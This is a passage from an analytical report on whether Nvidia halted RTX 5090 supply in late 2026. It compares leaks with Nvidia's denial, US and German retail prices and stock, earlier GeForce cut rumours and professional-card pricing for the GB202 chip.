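Case (b) is consistent with Fisher's statement if he was choosing his words carefully. Nvidia could have stopped allocating GB202 to gaming cards and still had enough finished kits to ship for some weeks. "Not discontinued" would then be correct in that Nvidia had issued no discontinuation notice, but it would be misleading, as would his emphasis on the card's importance. In practice, (b) differs from (c) mainly in what happens after the existing orders run out.

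The card maker's account is also consistent with a version of (d) in which Nvidia is making a small number of RTX 5090 kits and accepting orders for them only from selected companies. Fisher's statement would then be literally true, and the card maker would be right about its own orders, but the press reports would be wrong to refer to card makers in the plural. MEGAsizeGPU would also be wrong, because some new GB202 dies would still be going to GeForce. This explanation would become less likely if a second card maker, especially one of the largest, said that Nvidia was refusing its orders too.

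Case (a) already conflicted with the leaks, and neither Fisher nor the card maker gives any reason to think TSMC has stopped making the chip.

None of these statements establishes whether Nvidia will reopen orders. In early November, Lilly (2026) reported in *NVIDIA's GeForce RTX 5080 24GB Launch Rumor Hits A Major Roadblock* that card makers had not yet received design materials or test kits for the 24GB RTX 5080, the model that was supposed to take over at the top of the range. This is slight evidence against a planned replacement, because Nvidia would probably have had those materials ready before closing RTX 5090 orders if it had been planning an orderly change. A sudden shortage, or a quick decision to favor professional cards, would better explain why card makers did not have them.

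Olšan doubted Nvidia's denial, but pointed out that Nvidia could start allocating GB202 chips to gaming cards again if demand for AI hardware eased, and that card makers could resume production with the circuit boards and coolers they had already designed. He thought this might take half a year or a year, or might never happen.

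## Shop stock and prices before and after the reports

Shop prices were public, so reporters could check them without relying on anyone's account of Nvidia's plans. In the US, the big online shops had run out of their own stock of RTX 5090s by mid-September 2026, almost four weeks before the leaks of 10 October. German shops had nearly run out three days before the leaks.

### From $2,250 to $5,000 in a year

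On 1 September 2025 a Zotac RTX 5090 cost $2,250 in the US, $251 more than the list price. A year later the same card was the cheapest RTX 5090 in the country at $4,999, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's top-end RTX 5090 gaming GPU now costs at least $5,000*. In Germany the cheapest was an MSI model at €4,850, up from €2,249.

Much of the increase was recent. TechSpot's *A standard RTX 5090 now costs $5,090* put the US price at around $4,900 in late August, 20% higher than a month before and 41% higher than in February. That implies the price rose by about $600 between February and late July, from roughly $3,500 to $4,100, and by about $800 in the next month.

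German figures for the same summer are less consistent. Vecellio del Monego's *Grafikkarten-Preise*, published on the German site ComputerBase, lists the cheapest card at €4,250 on 31 July. His September article, *Steigende Preise und knappe Lager speisen EOL-Gerüchte*, gives a price of about €3,600 for a few models in early August. Tom's Hardware's figures imply roughly €4,050 for the MSI card at about that time. Price trackers probably catch different short-lived offers, so differences of a few hundred euros between sources mean little.

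### The shops run out in September

On 14 September, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's RTX 5090 vanishes from online retail in the US* reported that almost all of the shops' own stock had gone in less than a week. Newegg and Amazon still listed the card, but only from independent resellers. The cheapest offers were $6,395 on Amazon and $6,449 on Newegg, and some were $9,500 or more. Two days later, TechRadar's *Nvidia RTX 5090 GPU prices skyrocket to $9,000* found an Asus ROG Astral, one of the expensive models, at $9,659 from a reseller on Newegg. It had cost about $6,000 at the start of the month.

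These are asking prices, so a $9,500 listing doesn't show that anyone paid that much. Some of the sellers also seemed unreliable. The seller of the $6,449 card had an average rating of 2.8 out of 5, and recent customers of the Amazon seller complained that their orders had never arrived.

The jump is also larger than the shops' own price increases. On 8 November TechRadar's *Nvidia's RTX 5090 disappears from Lenovo and HP* found an out-of-stock Asus TUF model still listed at $5,099.99 on Newegg, with Newegg itself as the seller. That is within $10 of the price TechSpot had given for a TUF card on 1 September. Newegg had probably sold out at about the September price and left the page as it was. Once the shops' own cards were gone, the cheapest card on sale was a reseller's, so the lowest price could rise by more than a fifth in two weeks without any shop changing its prices.

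German stock ran down more slowly. In mid-September the cheapest card cost €5,300. In *Kaum noch Lagerware*, also for ComputerBase, Timm found 31 models in stock on 7 October, at €5,999 to €9,990. Fourteen of them were in stock at only one dealer each, and none at more than six. Almost no dealers except Alternate and Caseking had listed new arrivals. Timm concluded that the card had practically disappeared from German online shops. He did not know why, but suggested that Nvidia might be delivering fewer cards, that cards might not be reaching Germany, or that dealers further up the supply chain might be selling them directly to customers.

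### Prices after the leaks

On 10 October Lilly found four RTX 5090 models in stock at Best Buy, starting at $8,044.99. A week later Tom's Hardware reported a price of $8,500 on Amazon. American prices then fell, while those in Germany kept rising for a while. On 30 November Westphal (2026) reported in *Preise der Grafikkarte fallen*, on Hartware, that German prices had dropped below €7,200 after staying above €8,000. He relied on an article by Schilling from the same day, so the two reports count as one.

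| Date | Country | Price | Shop | Seller | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | US | $1,999 | List price | – | Tom's Hardware |
| 1 Sept 2025 | US | $2,250 | Not named | Unclear | Tom's Hardware |
| June 2026 | US | $4,299 (median) | Several | Unclear | Tom's Hardware |
| 31 July | Germany | From €4,250 | Not named | Unclear | Vecellio del Monego |
| 1 Sept | US | From $4,999 | Newegg | Unclear | Tom's Hardware |
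| 1 Sept | Germany | From €4,850 | Not named | Unclear | Tom's Hardware |
| 14 Sept | US | $6,395 to $9,500 or more | Amazon, Newegg | Resellers | Tom's Hardware |
| 16 Sept | US | $9,659 (Asus ROG Astral) | Newegg | Reseller | TechRadar |
| 16 Sept | Germany | From €5,300 | Not named | Unclear | Vecellio del Monego |
| 7 Oct | Germany | €5,999 to €9,990 | Several | Shops | Timm |
| 10 Oct | US | $8,044.99 to over $9,000 | Best Buy | Unclear | Lilly |
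| 17 Oct | US | $8,500 | Amazon | Unclear | Tom's Hardware |
| 8 Nov | US | $7,679.80 (Asus TUF) | Amazon | Unclear | TechRadar |
| 15 Nov | US | From $6,599 | Newegg | Newegg and others | Tom's Hardware |
| 30 Nov | Germany | Under €7,200 | Not named | Unclear | Westphal |

German prices include 19% sales tax, while American prices leave it out. Without the tax, €7,200 is about €6,050, or roughly $7,000 at the exchange rate Tom's Hardware used in September. So by the end of November, the card cost about as much before tax in Germany as at Newegg.

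In the US, the steepest rise came before the leaks. The lowest price in the table rose 61% between 1 September and 10 October. Lilly checked Best Buy within hours of the two posts on X, which gave sellers little time to react. The Amazon price a week later was only 6% higher than Best Buy's cheapest card, and Newegg's cheapest in mid-November was 18% lower. The prices are for different models at different shops, so the percentages are rough.

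Germany fits that pattern less well. The lowest price there rose by 24% in the five weeks before the leaks, then by at least a third between 7 October and a peak that Westphal does not date. Even after falling from that peak, the price was about a fifth higher than on 7 October. The leaks may have contributed by making buyers hurry. But the last German shops with stock may also simply have sold out in October, as the American ones had in September, leaving only the most expensive offers.

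On 27 October TechRadar predicted that the card would become even more expensive. In the US, prices had instead fallen by mid-November. In Germany, they may have kept rising for some weeks, depending on when they peaked, but they were also falling by the end of November. Westphal thought sellers might have cut prices because nobody was buying at the extreme ones any more. He also asked whether the fall was only temporary.

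### What the order of events rules out

The October leaks cannot have caused shortages in September. An earlier rumor might have contributed, since Vecellio del Monego reported on 16 September that some observers were already talking of the card's "End of Life". But that talk can't have spread very far, because three weeks later Timm, at the same site, wrote that there were no rumors that Nvidia had discontinued the card.

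The September shortage came before the October leaks, so the leaks did not start it. A halt could still have caused it. If Nvidia had stopped supplying kits in July or August, shops might have run out in September, before the news leaked. But a shortage of memory or a surge of orders from companies buying the card for AI work would also have emptied the shops, so the dates do not establish the cause.

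The empty shops may also have helped start the rumor. Anyone inventing a factory notice in early October would have had good reason to pick a card that buyers already could not find. Someone at a real factory who saw few kits arrive could have mistaken a gap in deliveries for the end of the product. So the shortage adds little support to the leaks or to Olšan's doubts about Fisher's denial, which were based partly on the shortage.

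### Removed listings

Tom's Hardware reported that by 17 October the RTX 5090 was missing from Nvidia's online store and several retailers had removed their listings. Olšan had treated the removals as official confirmation of the cancellation.

Removing an RTX 5090 product page suggests that a shop expects no cards soon, because a shop that expects more stock has some reason to keep the page's customer reviews and place in search results. The removal is weaker evidence that Nvidia has stopped making the card, because the shop can restore the page in minutes and its staff may know no more about Nvidia's plans than the press does.

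Nvidia knows its own plans, so its removal of the card is stronger evidence. But the removal mainly concerns the Founders Edition, which Lilly had found sold out at Best Buy a week earlier, and it does not show whether Asus or MSI could still get kits.

Nvidia later removed the RTX 5080 from its American store as well, as WinFuture's *Langsamer Tod der RTX-50-Serie* (2026) noted. The removal is consistent with the factory message, which had predicted the end of the 16GB RTX 5080, but also with the store hiding any product that is out of stock.

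On 8 November, Newegg still listed the MSI Suprim and Asus TUF versions of the RTX 5090, and the New York retailer B&H still listed two models at about $4,500 and $4,600, but all were out of stock. A week later, Newegg had RTX 5090s in stock again.

Complete PCs with the card were also selling out, but not at every company. TechRadar found no RTX 5090 PCs available to order from HP's or Lenovo's American store, while Dell and smaller builders such as Skytech still offered them. Price may explain part of the difference. HP's sold-out desktop was listed at $7,999.99, only $320 more than Amazon was charging for a card alone, while two of Dell's available configurations cost $10,499.99 and $13,499.99. HP's price was close to a bargain, so its desktop would have sold out quickly even if HP and Dell had received the same number of cards.

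### The return to Newegg

On 15 November Tom's Hardware counted 21 RTX 5090 models on sale at Newegg. Newegg itself sold and shipped 11 of them, and the rest came from other sellers. The resellers' cards are weak evidence about production, because a reseller could have bought them in August. Newegg's own 11 models are more useful evidence, because the shop had almost no stock of its own in mid-September and TechRadar had found several of its models unavailable a week before the restock.

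Newegg must therefore have received cards in November or put on sale cards that it had been holding. The first is more likely, because a shop with cards in its warehouse had good reason to sell them in October, when competing offers started at about $8,000. But cards that reached Newegg in November were not necessarily newly made. A card maker or distributor could have held them while prices were rising and released them when prices began to fall. WinFuture dates a slight fall in GeForce prices to early November, shortly before the restock. That timing fits this explanation, but it fits equally well with a new delivery that pushed prices down.

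The cards' serial numbers could help settle this, because many card makers include the month or week of manufacture in them. If buyers found cards built in late October or November, kits were probably still reaching factories around the time of the leaks. Cards built in July would suggest that somebody had been holding old stock.

A count of the models in stock on one day also doesn't show how many cards there were or how long they lasted. Eleven models could mean eleven cards or several thousand. If Newegg still had most of the models weeks later, it may have been getting regular deliveries, or few people may be willing to pay $6,599.

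The restock makes it less likely that Nvidia ended supply early and completely. If Nvidia had delivered its last kits in July, some kits would have had to sit unused, or the cards made from them unsold, for about four months while prices reached the highest in the card's history. That could happen with a few cards, but it is less plausible for 11 models at one shop.

A stop around the start of October is still quite possible. Whether Nvidia closed new orders or stopped allocating GB202 chips to gaming cards, cards built from kits it had already promised would still be reaching shops in November. Only restocks well into 2027 would start to suggest that production had continued at a low level, because the promised kits would have run out by then.

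### How much of the rise was specific to the RTX 5090

Graphics cards in general became much more expensive in the same months. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026), published on 2 November, found that prices had risen by 35% in three months. For each model, TechSpot looks up the cheapest offer on a price-comparison site in each of 10 countries and checks that the card is available at that price. It compares the October prices with those of September and February.

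The method excludes listings for cards that are out of stock, which helps in a shortage. But one shop's price can determine the figure for a whole country, and when that shop sells out, the figure rises to the next cheapest offer. TechSpot's US figure for the RTX 5050, Nvidia's cheapest card of this generation, rose from $310 to $420 in a month, while most other countries saw only small increases.

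TechSpot also found that prices of AMD's Radeon cards were rising faster than GeForce prices, and that Intel's cards were getting more expensive too. A shortage that affects every manufacturer, such as a memory shortage, explains these increases much better than a decision by Nvidia about GB202. Such a decision could raise AMD's and Intel's prices only indirectly, for example if disappointed Nvidia customers bought their cards instead.

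The general rise accounts for much of the RTX 5090's increase in Germany before the leaks. The cheapest card there went up by 41% between 31 July and 7 October, a little more than the survey's 35%. The comparison depends on the starting price, though. Measured from the €3,600 that Vecellio del Monego gave for early August, the rise would be 67%. In the US, the card's lowest price almost doubled between late July and 10 October, a far larger rise than in the market as a whole.

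Stock is better evidence that something was different about the RTX 5090. On the day Timm found no RTX 5090 model at more than six German dealers, many RTX 5080 and RTX 5070 Ti models were in stock at over a dozen. So a general shortage doesn't fully explain the RTX 5090's scarcity. Nvidia might have been allocating fewer chips to the RTX 5090, but the card's 32GB of memory and appeal to AI buyers would also have made it run out first.

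### The price rises of November

In early November there were reports that Nvidia itself was about to raise prices. Leong (2026), in *GeForce RTX 50 GPUs Tipped For Big Price Hikes This Month*, wrote that Nvidia was starting increases of up to $500 over its list prices. But the X post he reproduced cited a source in China's distribution trade and listed increases by card maker. Colorful was adding $330 to $500 to the RTX 5090 D V2, one of the variants for China, and Galax was adding $30 to the RTX 5060. These appear to be changes in what card makers charge Chinese dealers. The post did not mention Nvidia's list prices, which are the retail prices Nvidia recommends.

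At least some of the Chinese increases took effect. On 25 November WinFuture reported that Colorful had raised its wholesale price for the RTX 5090 D V2 by up to 3,300 yuan, or about €454, while Galax had reportedly only prepared similar changes. Colorful may still have been supplying that card to dealers in November, although the factory message had said that production of the D variants would end too. Its cards, like Newegg's, could have come from earlier kits.

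Increases in Chinese wholesale prices have recently reached Western shops. On 27 July Nasir (2026), in *MSI and Colorful raise Nvidia RTX 50-series prices in China*, reported increases of up to 59%. Two weeks later Tom's Hardware's *GeForce RTX 50-series GPU prices spike as much as 39%* reported that the rises had reached the US. With a similar delay, the November increases should have reached Western shops in the second half of the month. Instead, on 30 November Westphal found that German prices were falling for the RTX 5090, the RTX 5080 and some lower-priced GeForce cards. Radeon prices had not started to fall. The Chinese increase of $500 may have been too small to notice, since it is less than a tenth of the price of Newegg's cheapest RTX 5090.

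TechRadar's *Nvidia RTX 5080 to cost $3,000* discussed larger price increases on 10 November, but these were still only a rumor. WinFuture expected prices to rise again because Nvidia had reportedly told card makers that it would deliver 20 to 30% fewer gaming GPUs between November and January. That report came from a Chinese trade forum through VideoCardz, and it did not specify which models were affected or whether the cut applied outside China. If the cut is real, it would probably take some weeks to affect shops, so the falling prices at the end of November do not contradict it.

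## How earlier reports of GeForce cuts turned out

The 20 to 30% cut reported for the winter of 2026 follows at least six similar claims. Between May 2025 and February 2026, leakers and the press reported that Nvidia was reducing GeForce supply, ending a card or holding back new ones. Leakers can be right that supply fell but wrong that a product ended. Most of these reports are now old enough to compare with what later reached the shops.

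### The RTX 5090D in China

In one case, Nvidia stopped taking orders and the card never came back. In early May 2025, Notebookcheck's *Chinese gamers now have no access to RTX 5090* (2025) covered the RTX 5090D, the Chinese version of the RTX 5090. According to Board Channels, a Chinese forum for the graphics-card trade, Nvidia was refusing new orders for the card and not delivering GPUs that card makers had already ordered. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Reportedly Suspends RTX 5090D Shipments in China amid U.S. Export Curbs* (2025), citing the Chinese outlet mydrivers, added that Nvidia had canceled all unfilled orders. Nvidia made no official comment at the time, according to Notebookcheck.

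Notebookcheck thought the stop might apply only to the second quarter. But in August Nvidia launched a replacement, the RTX 5090D V2, with 24GB of memory instead of 32GB at the same $2,299 price (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia RTX 5090D V2 limits AI performance even more*). Pabia (2025), in *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090D v2 Launched in China for Same Price*, already called the original card "now-discontinued".

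Mydrivers had also guessed at the reason, suspecting that the card broke US export rules because it had either too much computing power or too much memory bandwidth. The V2 has the same rated AI performance as the original but 25% less bandwidth, so bandwidth was probably the problem.

This precedent makes the October 2026 leaks more plausible, because the RTX 5090D used the same GB202 die and the first sign of its end was that card makers could not order it. But the cause in 2025 was an export rule, which Nvidia could not wait out in the way it could a parts shortage that might ease within months. Nvidia also reportedly canceled existing orders in 2025, and only Internetua's version of the 2026 story includes anything similar.

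### Production cuts and shipment figures

Another Board Channels post appeared later that May, and TweakTown's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 50 series GPU rumored production cut* (2025) translated it. The post estimated that shipments of RTX 50 GPUs to the Chinese market would be 20 to 30% lower in June than in May, and said the reason was "completely unknown". Separately, it warned that preparations for GB300, a data-center AI chip, might take factory capacity from gaming GPUs. TweakTown's summary combined the two points into a claim that Nvidia was cutting production of the whole series by 20 to 30% to make room for GB300.

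That broader claim was wrong. Jon Peddie Research, an analyst firm, estimates how many graphics cards all manufacturers ship worldwide. Its estimates were 11.6 million for April to June 2025 (Peddie, 2025, *Q2’25 PC graphics add-in board shipments increased 27.0% from last quarter*) and 12.0 million for the next quarter (Jon Peddie Research, 2025, *Global add-in board market $8.8 billion in Q3’25*). Nvidia's share was 94% and then 92%, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Now Controls Over 90% Of PC Graphics Card Market* (2026), so about 10.9 million and then 11.0 million of those cards had Nvidia chips.

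Nvidia's accounts are consistent with this. Nvidia reported gaming revenue of $3.8 billion for February to April 2025. GamesBeat gave a figure of $4.3 billion for August to October, down 1% from the previous quarter. Revenue therefore rose by about 14% in May to July, the quarter in which the cut was supposed to start. The forum's original claim may still have been correct, because a one-month fall in one country could easily go unnoticed in a worldwide quarterly total.

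Reports of cuts for 2026, including Benchlife's, began to appear in late 2025. The shipment estimates do not show a fall as large as the 15 to 20% that MEGAsizeGPU claimed in January. The figures for 2026 come from Peddie's *Q1’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -0.6% from last quarter*, *Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter*, and *Q3’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -9.9% from last quarter* (2026).

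| Quarter | Cards shipped worldwide, all makers | Change on a year earlier | What leakers had claimed for the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | About 9.1 million | – | – |
| Q2 2025 | 11.6 million | +22% | 20 to 30% less supply in China in June than in May |
| Q3 2025 | 12.0 million | +48% | – |
| Q4 2025 | 11.5 to 11.9 million | – | – |
| Q1 2026 | 11.8 million | +28% | 15 to 20% fewer GPUs; a pause for most RTX 50 cards |
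| Q2 2026 | 12.5 million | +7% | The same pause, until at least the third quarter |
| Q3 2026 | 11.2 million | −7% | – |

The totals for the first and last quarters of 2025 are calculated from the firm's published percentage changes. Its successive releases imply slightly different totals for the last quarter. Some of its other percentages also conflict. For example, it reported a 10% rise in the second quarter of 2026, but its totals imply about 6%.

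Even so, either the cut was much smaller than MEGAsizeGPU said, or Nvidia soon reversed it. Nvidia had 94% of the market at the end of 2025, or roughly 11 million cards a quarter. By the second quarter of 2026 its share was 90%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Desktop graphics card shipments hit four-year high of 12.5 million*, which is again about 11 million. A cut of 15 to 20% would have left about 9 million. To cover the gap from stock, card makers would have needed about 2 million spare GPUs for each quarter, which seems unlikely.

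Jon Peddie Research's *Q4’25 PC graphics AIB shipments decreased 4.4% from last quarter* also forecast that the market would shrink by almost 10% in 2026. The market grew by about 9% over the first three quarters, and shipments in the last quarter would have to drop below 5 million for the forecast to come true.

Supply was still tight. Peddie attributed the slight fall at the start of 2026 to high prices and limited memory. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, warned investors that supply constraints would hold back the gaming business from that quarter on, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia blockbuster quarter eases AI spending fears*. Peddie explained a jump in high-end sales in the spring by saying that buyers were hurrying to get cards before prices rose further. Cards were therefore hard to find even though more were being shipped than a year earlier. People at card makers or shops would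 notice the unfilled orders and could easily mistake them for a sign of a production cut.

Nvidia's accounts can no longer help settle such questions, because Nvidia has stopped reporting gaming revenue separately. Gaming revenue fell 13% to $3.7 billion in the quarter to January 2026, which Nvidia attributed to inventories returning to normal after the holidays, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s QoQ Gaming Revenue Takes a Hit*. Blackwood's *Nvidia results for the first quarter and Fiscal 2027* notes that from the next quarter Nvidia reported only two divisions, Data Center and Edge Computing. Edge Computing combines gaming with workstations, cars and robots. Its revenue grew because of workstation demand, while demand for consumer PCs slowed, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA moves gaming segment under Edge Computing*.

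Shipments did eventually fall, by 9.9% in the third quarter of 2026. They normally rise in that quarter, by an average of 13.6% over ten years, according to Peddie (2026) in *Graphics board shipments fall as costs rise*. He listed tighter GPU supply as one cause, along with prices that many buyers would not pay and purchases that buyers had already made in the spring. The decline that leakers had expected in January came about half a year late and was partly due to weak demand.

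### The RTX 5070 Ti and the six-month pause

The claim that the RTX 5070 Ti had been discontinued came from a better-placed source than most leaks. In January 2026 the YouTube channel Hardware Unboxed asked Asus for samples of the card, and an Asus press representative replied that it was "end of life", according to 80 Level's *No, NVIDIA Is Not Canceling RTX 5070 Ti*. Shops in Australia and elsewhere also told the channel they could not get the card from distributors, according to GosuGamers' *ASUS confirms RTX 5070 Ti and 5060 Ti 16GB are not discontinued*.

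Nvidia, Asus and MSI quickly denied the reports. Tom's Guide's *'Demand for GeForce RTX GPUs is strong'* (2026) quotes Nvidia as saying on 15 January that memory supply was constrained but that "we continue to ship all GeForce SKUs" (models). Asus withdrew its representative's remark. Its *Public Statement to Clarify Recent Reports* said that memory supply had temporarily affected production, but that this "should not be interpreted as a production halt or product retirement". PC Gamer's *Asus and MSI have now both clarified the RTX 5070 Ti* reports that MSI also denied the card had reached end of life.

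The RTX 5070 Ti stayed on sale. It sold for $900 on 22 June, its lowest price of the year (Kampman, 2026, *Get this Asus Prime RTX 5070 Ti for just $900*). Newegg had one for $1,099 on 6 October (Shields, 2026, *Buy an Nvidia RTX 5070 Ti 16GB for only $1099*), and Best Buy had an Asus model for $1,199 on 23 November (Kampman, 2026, *Grab this $1199 Asus Prime RTX 5070 Ti*). The claim that the card had been discontinued was therefore wrong, although Asus confirmed in a statement that fewer were being made for a time.

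Nvidia kept the RTX 5070 Ti in production even though, as HWCooling pointed out, the same amount of memory could go into the more profitable RTX 5080. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Reportedly Shifted 75% Of GPU Supply* covered an unconfirmed report that Nvidia was concentrating three-quarters of its supply on three models. If that was true, Nvidia favored other cards for a while without dropping the RTX 5070 Ti.

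Another claim from early 2026 included the RTX 5090. The YouTube channel Moore's Law Is Dead quoted three unnamed sources, whom it described as a distributor, a major retailer and a card maker. TweakTown's *NVIDIA rumored to halt RTX 5060 production* reproduced their remarks. After calls with card makers, the distributor said that Nvidia had sold too many AI chips in advance and had to pause almost all RTX 50 production until at least the third quarter. It said the RTX 5090, the RTX 5070 Ti and the RTX 5060 would soon be "unobtanium". The card maker said it could effectively buy kits for only four models, none of which was the RTX 5090.

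Tech4Gamers' *Nvidia Reportedly Pausing RTX 50 Series Supply For 6 Months* then dropped the "almost" and said that production of all of Nvidia's new GPUs would halt. Graphics card shipments went on to reach their highest quarterly total in four years, and about 90% of the cards had Nvidia chips. The RTX 5070 Ti reached its lowest price of the year in June, and several American shops were still selling the RTX 5090 that month. The prediction was wrong about both cards, but it may have been right about the RTX 5060, since the public shipment figures are not broken down by model.

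The card maker's statement is very similar to the one an unnamed card maker made about the RTX 5090 in October. If Nvidia was refusing to sell the first company RTX 5090 kits early in 2026, the refusal was either temporary or limited to some customers, because the card remained on sale into the summer.

### The Super cards and the leakers' records

Leakers did better on the RTX 50 Super, a refresh of the series that the industry had expected at the CES trade show in January 2026. It did not appear there, and HWCooling reported that MEGAsizeGPU expected no new Nvidia gaming cards all year. In February the American news site The Information reported the same, citing anonymous sources, and said Nvidia would also cut production of its current cards. When Insider Gaming (2026) asked about this, Nvidia did not deny it but repeated its January statement about shipping all models, which did not cover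 the unreleased Super cards.

So far the leakers have been right. Peddie cited the lack of product launches as one reason for weak third-quarter sales. In early November card makers still had no design materials for the rumored 24GB RTX 5080, so a launch before the end of the year is very unlikely. Whether Nvidia has canceled the Super cards or only delayed them is still unknown.

MEGAsizeGPU has therefore been more accurate about products than about quantities. He also gave the name of the RTX 5090D V2 before its launch, as TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new GeForce RTX 5090 D v2* reported in 2025. His one numerical claim about supply, the 15 to 20% cut, does not match the shipment figures. His October post about the RTX 5090 falls between the two categories, because it is a claim about how Nvidia divides its chips but implies the end of a product.

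Board Channels has a similar record. It was right about the RTX 5090D, and it said the V2 would go on sale on 12 August 2025, according to Khan's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 D V2 Will Reportedly Debut On 5th August*. Pabia found the card at major Chinese retailers on 14 August. People in the trade would know such dates, because card makers and shops have to prepare for a launch. They are also well placed to see deliveries in China, but not Nvidia's worldwide production. The Chinese trade forum behind the latest 20 to 30% claim may have the same limitation, whether or not it is Board Channels.

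### Applying the record to the RTX 5090

| Claim | Source | Nvidia's response | Did supply fall? | Did the product end? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090D orders stopped, May 2025 | Board Channels, mydrivers | No official comment | Yes | Yes, replaced in August |
| 20 to 30% less RTX 50 supply, June 2025 | Board Channels | None reported | Not worldwide; unknown for China | Not claimed |
| Cuts for 2026, including 15 to 20% fewer GPUs | Benchlife, MEGAsizeGPU | Said it was shipping all models | Not in the first half; yes in the third quarter | Not claimed |
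| RTX 5070 Ti at end of life, January 2026 | Asus press representative | Said it was shipping all models | Yes, for a time | No |
| Pause until at least the third quarter of 2026 | Moore's Law Is Dead | None reported | Not overall; unknown for the RTX 5060 | No for the RTX 5090 |
| No RTX 50 Super in 2026 | MEGAsizeGPU, The Information | Repeated its January statement | Not applicable | Not launched so far |

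Leakers' claims about total GeForce supply were mostly wrong or premature. Their claims that products were ending also seem to have been unreliable, though the evidence for this is weak. They were more accurate about shortages of particular models, such as the RTX 5070 Ti. This suggests that their reports of an RTX 5090 shortage are more credible than their reports that Nvidia has stopped making the card.

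Nvidia did not wrongly deny the end of a card in any of these cases. It made no comment on the RTX 5090D, which did end, and said it was still shipping the RTX 5070 Ti, which survived. This gives Fisher's denial some weight. But only the RTX 5070 Ti case really tests such a denial, and in that case Asus and MSI publicly backed Nvidia in January. The card maker quoted about the RTX 5090 in October anonymously contradicted Nvidia.

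The RTX 5090 shortage also looks worse than the RTX 5070 Ti shortage in January. Some shops could not order the RTX 5070 Ti then, but in September the big American online shops ran out of nearly all their own RTX 5090s. The RTX 5090 may therefore be more likely to have been discontinued than the RTX 5070 Ti was.

Leaving aside the RTX 5060, three of the claims were about an existing card being discontinued or becoming unobtainable (the RTX 5090D, the RTX 5070 Ti and the RTX 5090), and one came true. With one success in three, a standard 95% confidence interval is about 1% to 91%, so the record gives hardly any basis for a numerical estimate. The interval also assumes that the cases are independent, but four of the six claims date mainly from the first two months of 2026 and concern the same memory shortage, and MEGAsizeGPU was a source for two of them.

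The selection is also skewed toward claims that the press found interesting, and the end of a popular card makes a better story than a normal month of deliveries. It leaves out rumors that no site picked up, which probably makes leakers look more accurate than they are. It also leaves out any cards that Nvidia retired quietly without a leak, which would make Nvidia look more open than it is.

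## Why the same chip earns more in a professional card

Nvidia would very probably gain from the move the leakers described, which is useful evidence because the record of earlier leaks is a poor guide to whether this one is true. The RTX Pro 6000 uses the same GB202 die as the RTX 5090 but cost about four times as much at launch. By August 2026, it cost eight times the RTX 5090's list price. The gain would be smaller, and could disappear, if Nvidia is short of memory rather than dies.

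### What the professional cards cost

The price of the RTX Pro 6000 has almost doubled since its launch. The card launched in March 2025 at $8,565, with pre-orders at $7,673 (Gizchina, *Nvidia RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell Price Jumps to $13,250*, 2026). Nvidia raised the price to $13,250 in June 2026, 55% above the original list price (Liu, *Nvidia raises RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell GPU pricing to $13,250*, 2026). By mid-August it was asking $16,000 (TechSpot, *Nvidia raises RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell price to a staggering $16,000*). Parvez still gave that figure on 26 September (*Why NVIDIA's most powerful GPU is so rarely sold to consumers*, 2026).

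TechSpot attributed the increases to the memory shortage. Gizchina, citing Tom's Hardware, attributed only 8% to manufacturing costs. That could mean 8% of the increase or 8 of the 55 percentage points, but either way Nvidia raised the price mostly because buyers would pay it.

In September Nvidia added a more relevant card, the RTX Pro 5500, with 84GB of memory. BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026), a Reuters story, gives a price of about $11,400 per card for three large Chinese customers. TechRadar's *The RTX PRO 5500 runs the exact same GB202 configuration* reports a price of $17,999 from an American reseller, SHI Government Solutions. The American price looks high, because it would make the RTX Pro 5500 more expensive than the RTX Pro 6000, which has more cores and more memory. The Chinese price comes from anonymous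 sources, but it applies to orders for millions of cards, so it is probably closer to what Nvidia could expect for most of these cards.

The smaller RTX Pro 5000 comes with 48GB or 72GB of memory. Nvidia has announced general availability of the 72GB version without giving a price. To earn as much per gigabyte as an RTX 5090 at list price, the two versions would have to sell for at least $3,000 and $4,500.

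### Per die and per gigabyte

| Card | Date of price | Price | Price per die, relative to an RTX 5090 at list | Price per GB of memory | Price per GB, relative to an RTX 5090 at list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090, list price | Jan 2025 | $1,999 | 1.0 | $62 | 1.0 |
| RTX Pro 6000 | Mar 2025 | $8,565 | 4.3 | $89 | 1.4 |
| RTX Pro 6000 | June 2026 | $13,250 | 6.6 | $138 | 2.2 |
| RTX Pro 6000 | Aug 2026 | $16,000 | 8.0 | $167 | 2.7 |
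| RTX Pro 5500, Chinese orders | Oct 2026 | $11,400 | 5.7 | $136 | 2.2 |
| RTX Pro 5500, US listing | Nov 2026 | $17,999 | 9.0 | $214 | 3.4 |
| RTX 5090, cheapest at Newegg | Nov 2026 | $6,599 | 3.3 | $206 | 3.3 |

The ratio that matters depends on whether Nvidia is short of dies or memory. If it has 100 GB202 dies and all the memory it wants, it can make 100 RTX Pro 6000s, worth $1.6 million at the August price, or 100 RTX 5090s, worth about $200,000 at list price. If it has plenty of dies but only 9,600GB of memory, it can make 100 RTX Pro 6000s or 300 RTX 5090s, and the RTX 5090s would be worth about $600,000. The professional cards would then be worth about 2.7 times as much as the RTX 5090s, down from about eight times.

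In early 2026, memory seemed scarcer than the chips. HWCooling called GDDR7 the main constraint and cited reports that Nvidia was favoring the most expensive card for each amount of memory, such as the 8GB RTX 5060 Ti over the RTX 5060. The shortage has not eased since. According to TechSpot, Kwak Noh-Jung, the head of memory maker SK Hynix, expects 2027 to be the industry's worst year and demand to exceed supply beyond 2030. The report of the card maker's refused orders, which TechRadar traces to the German overclocker der8auer, does not show which was scarcer in October.

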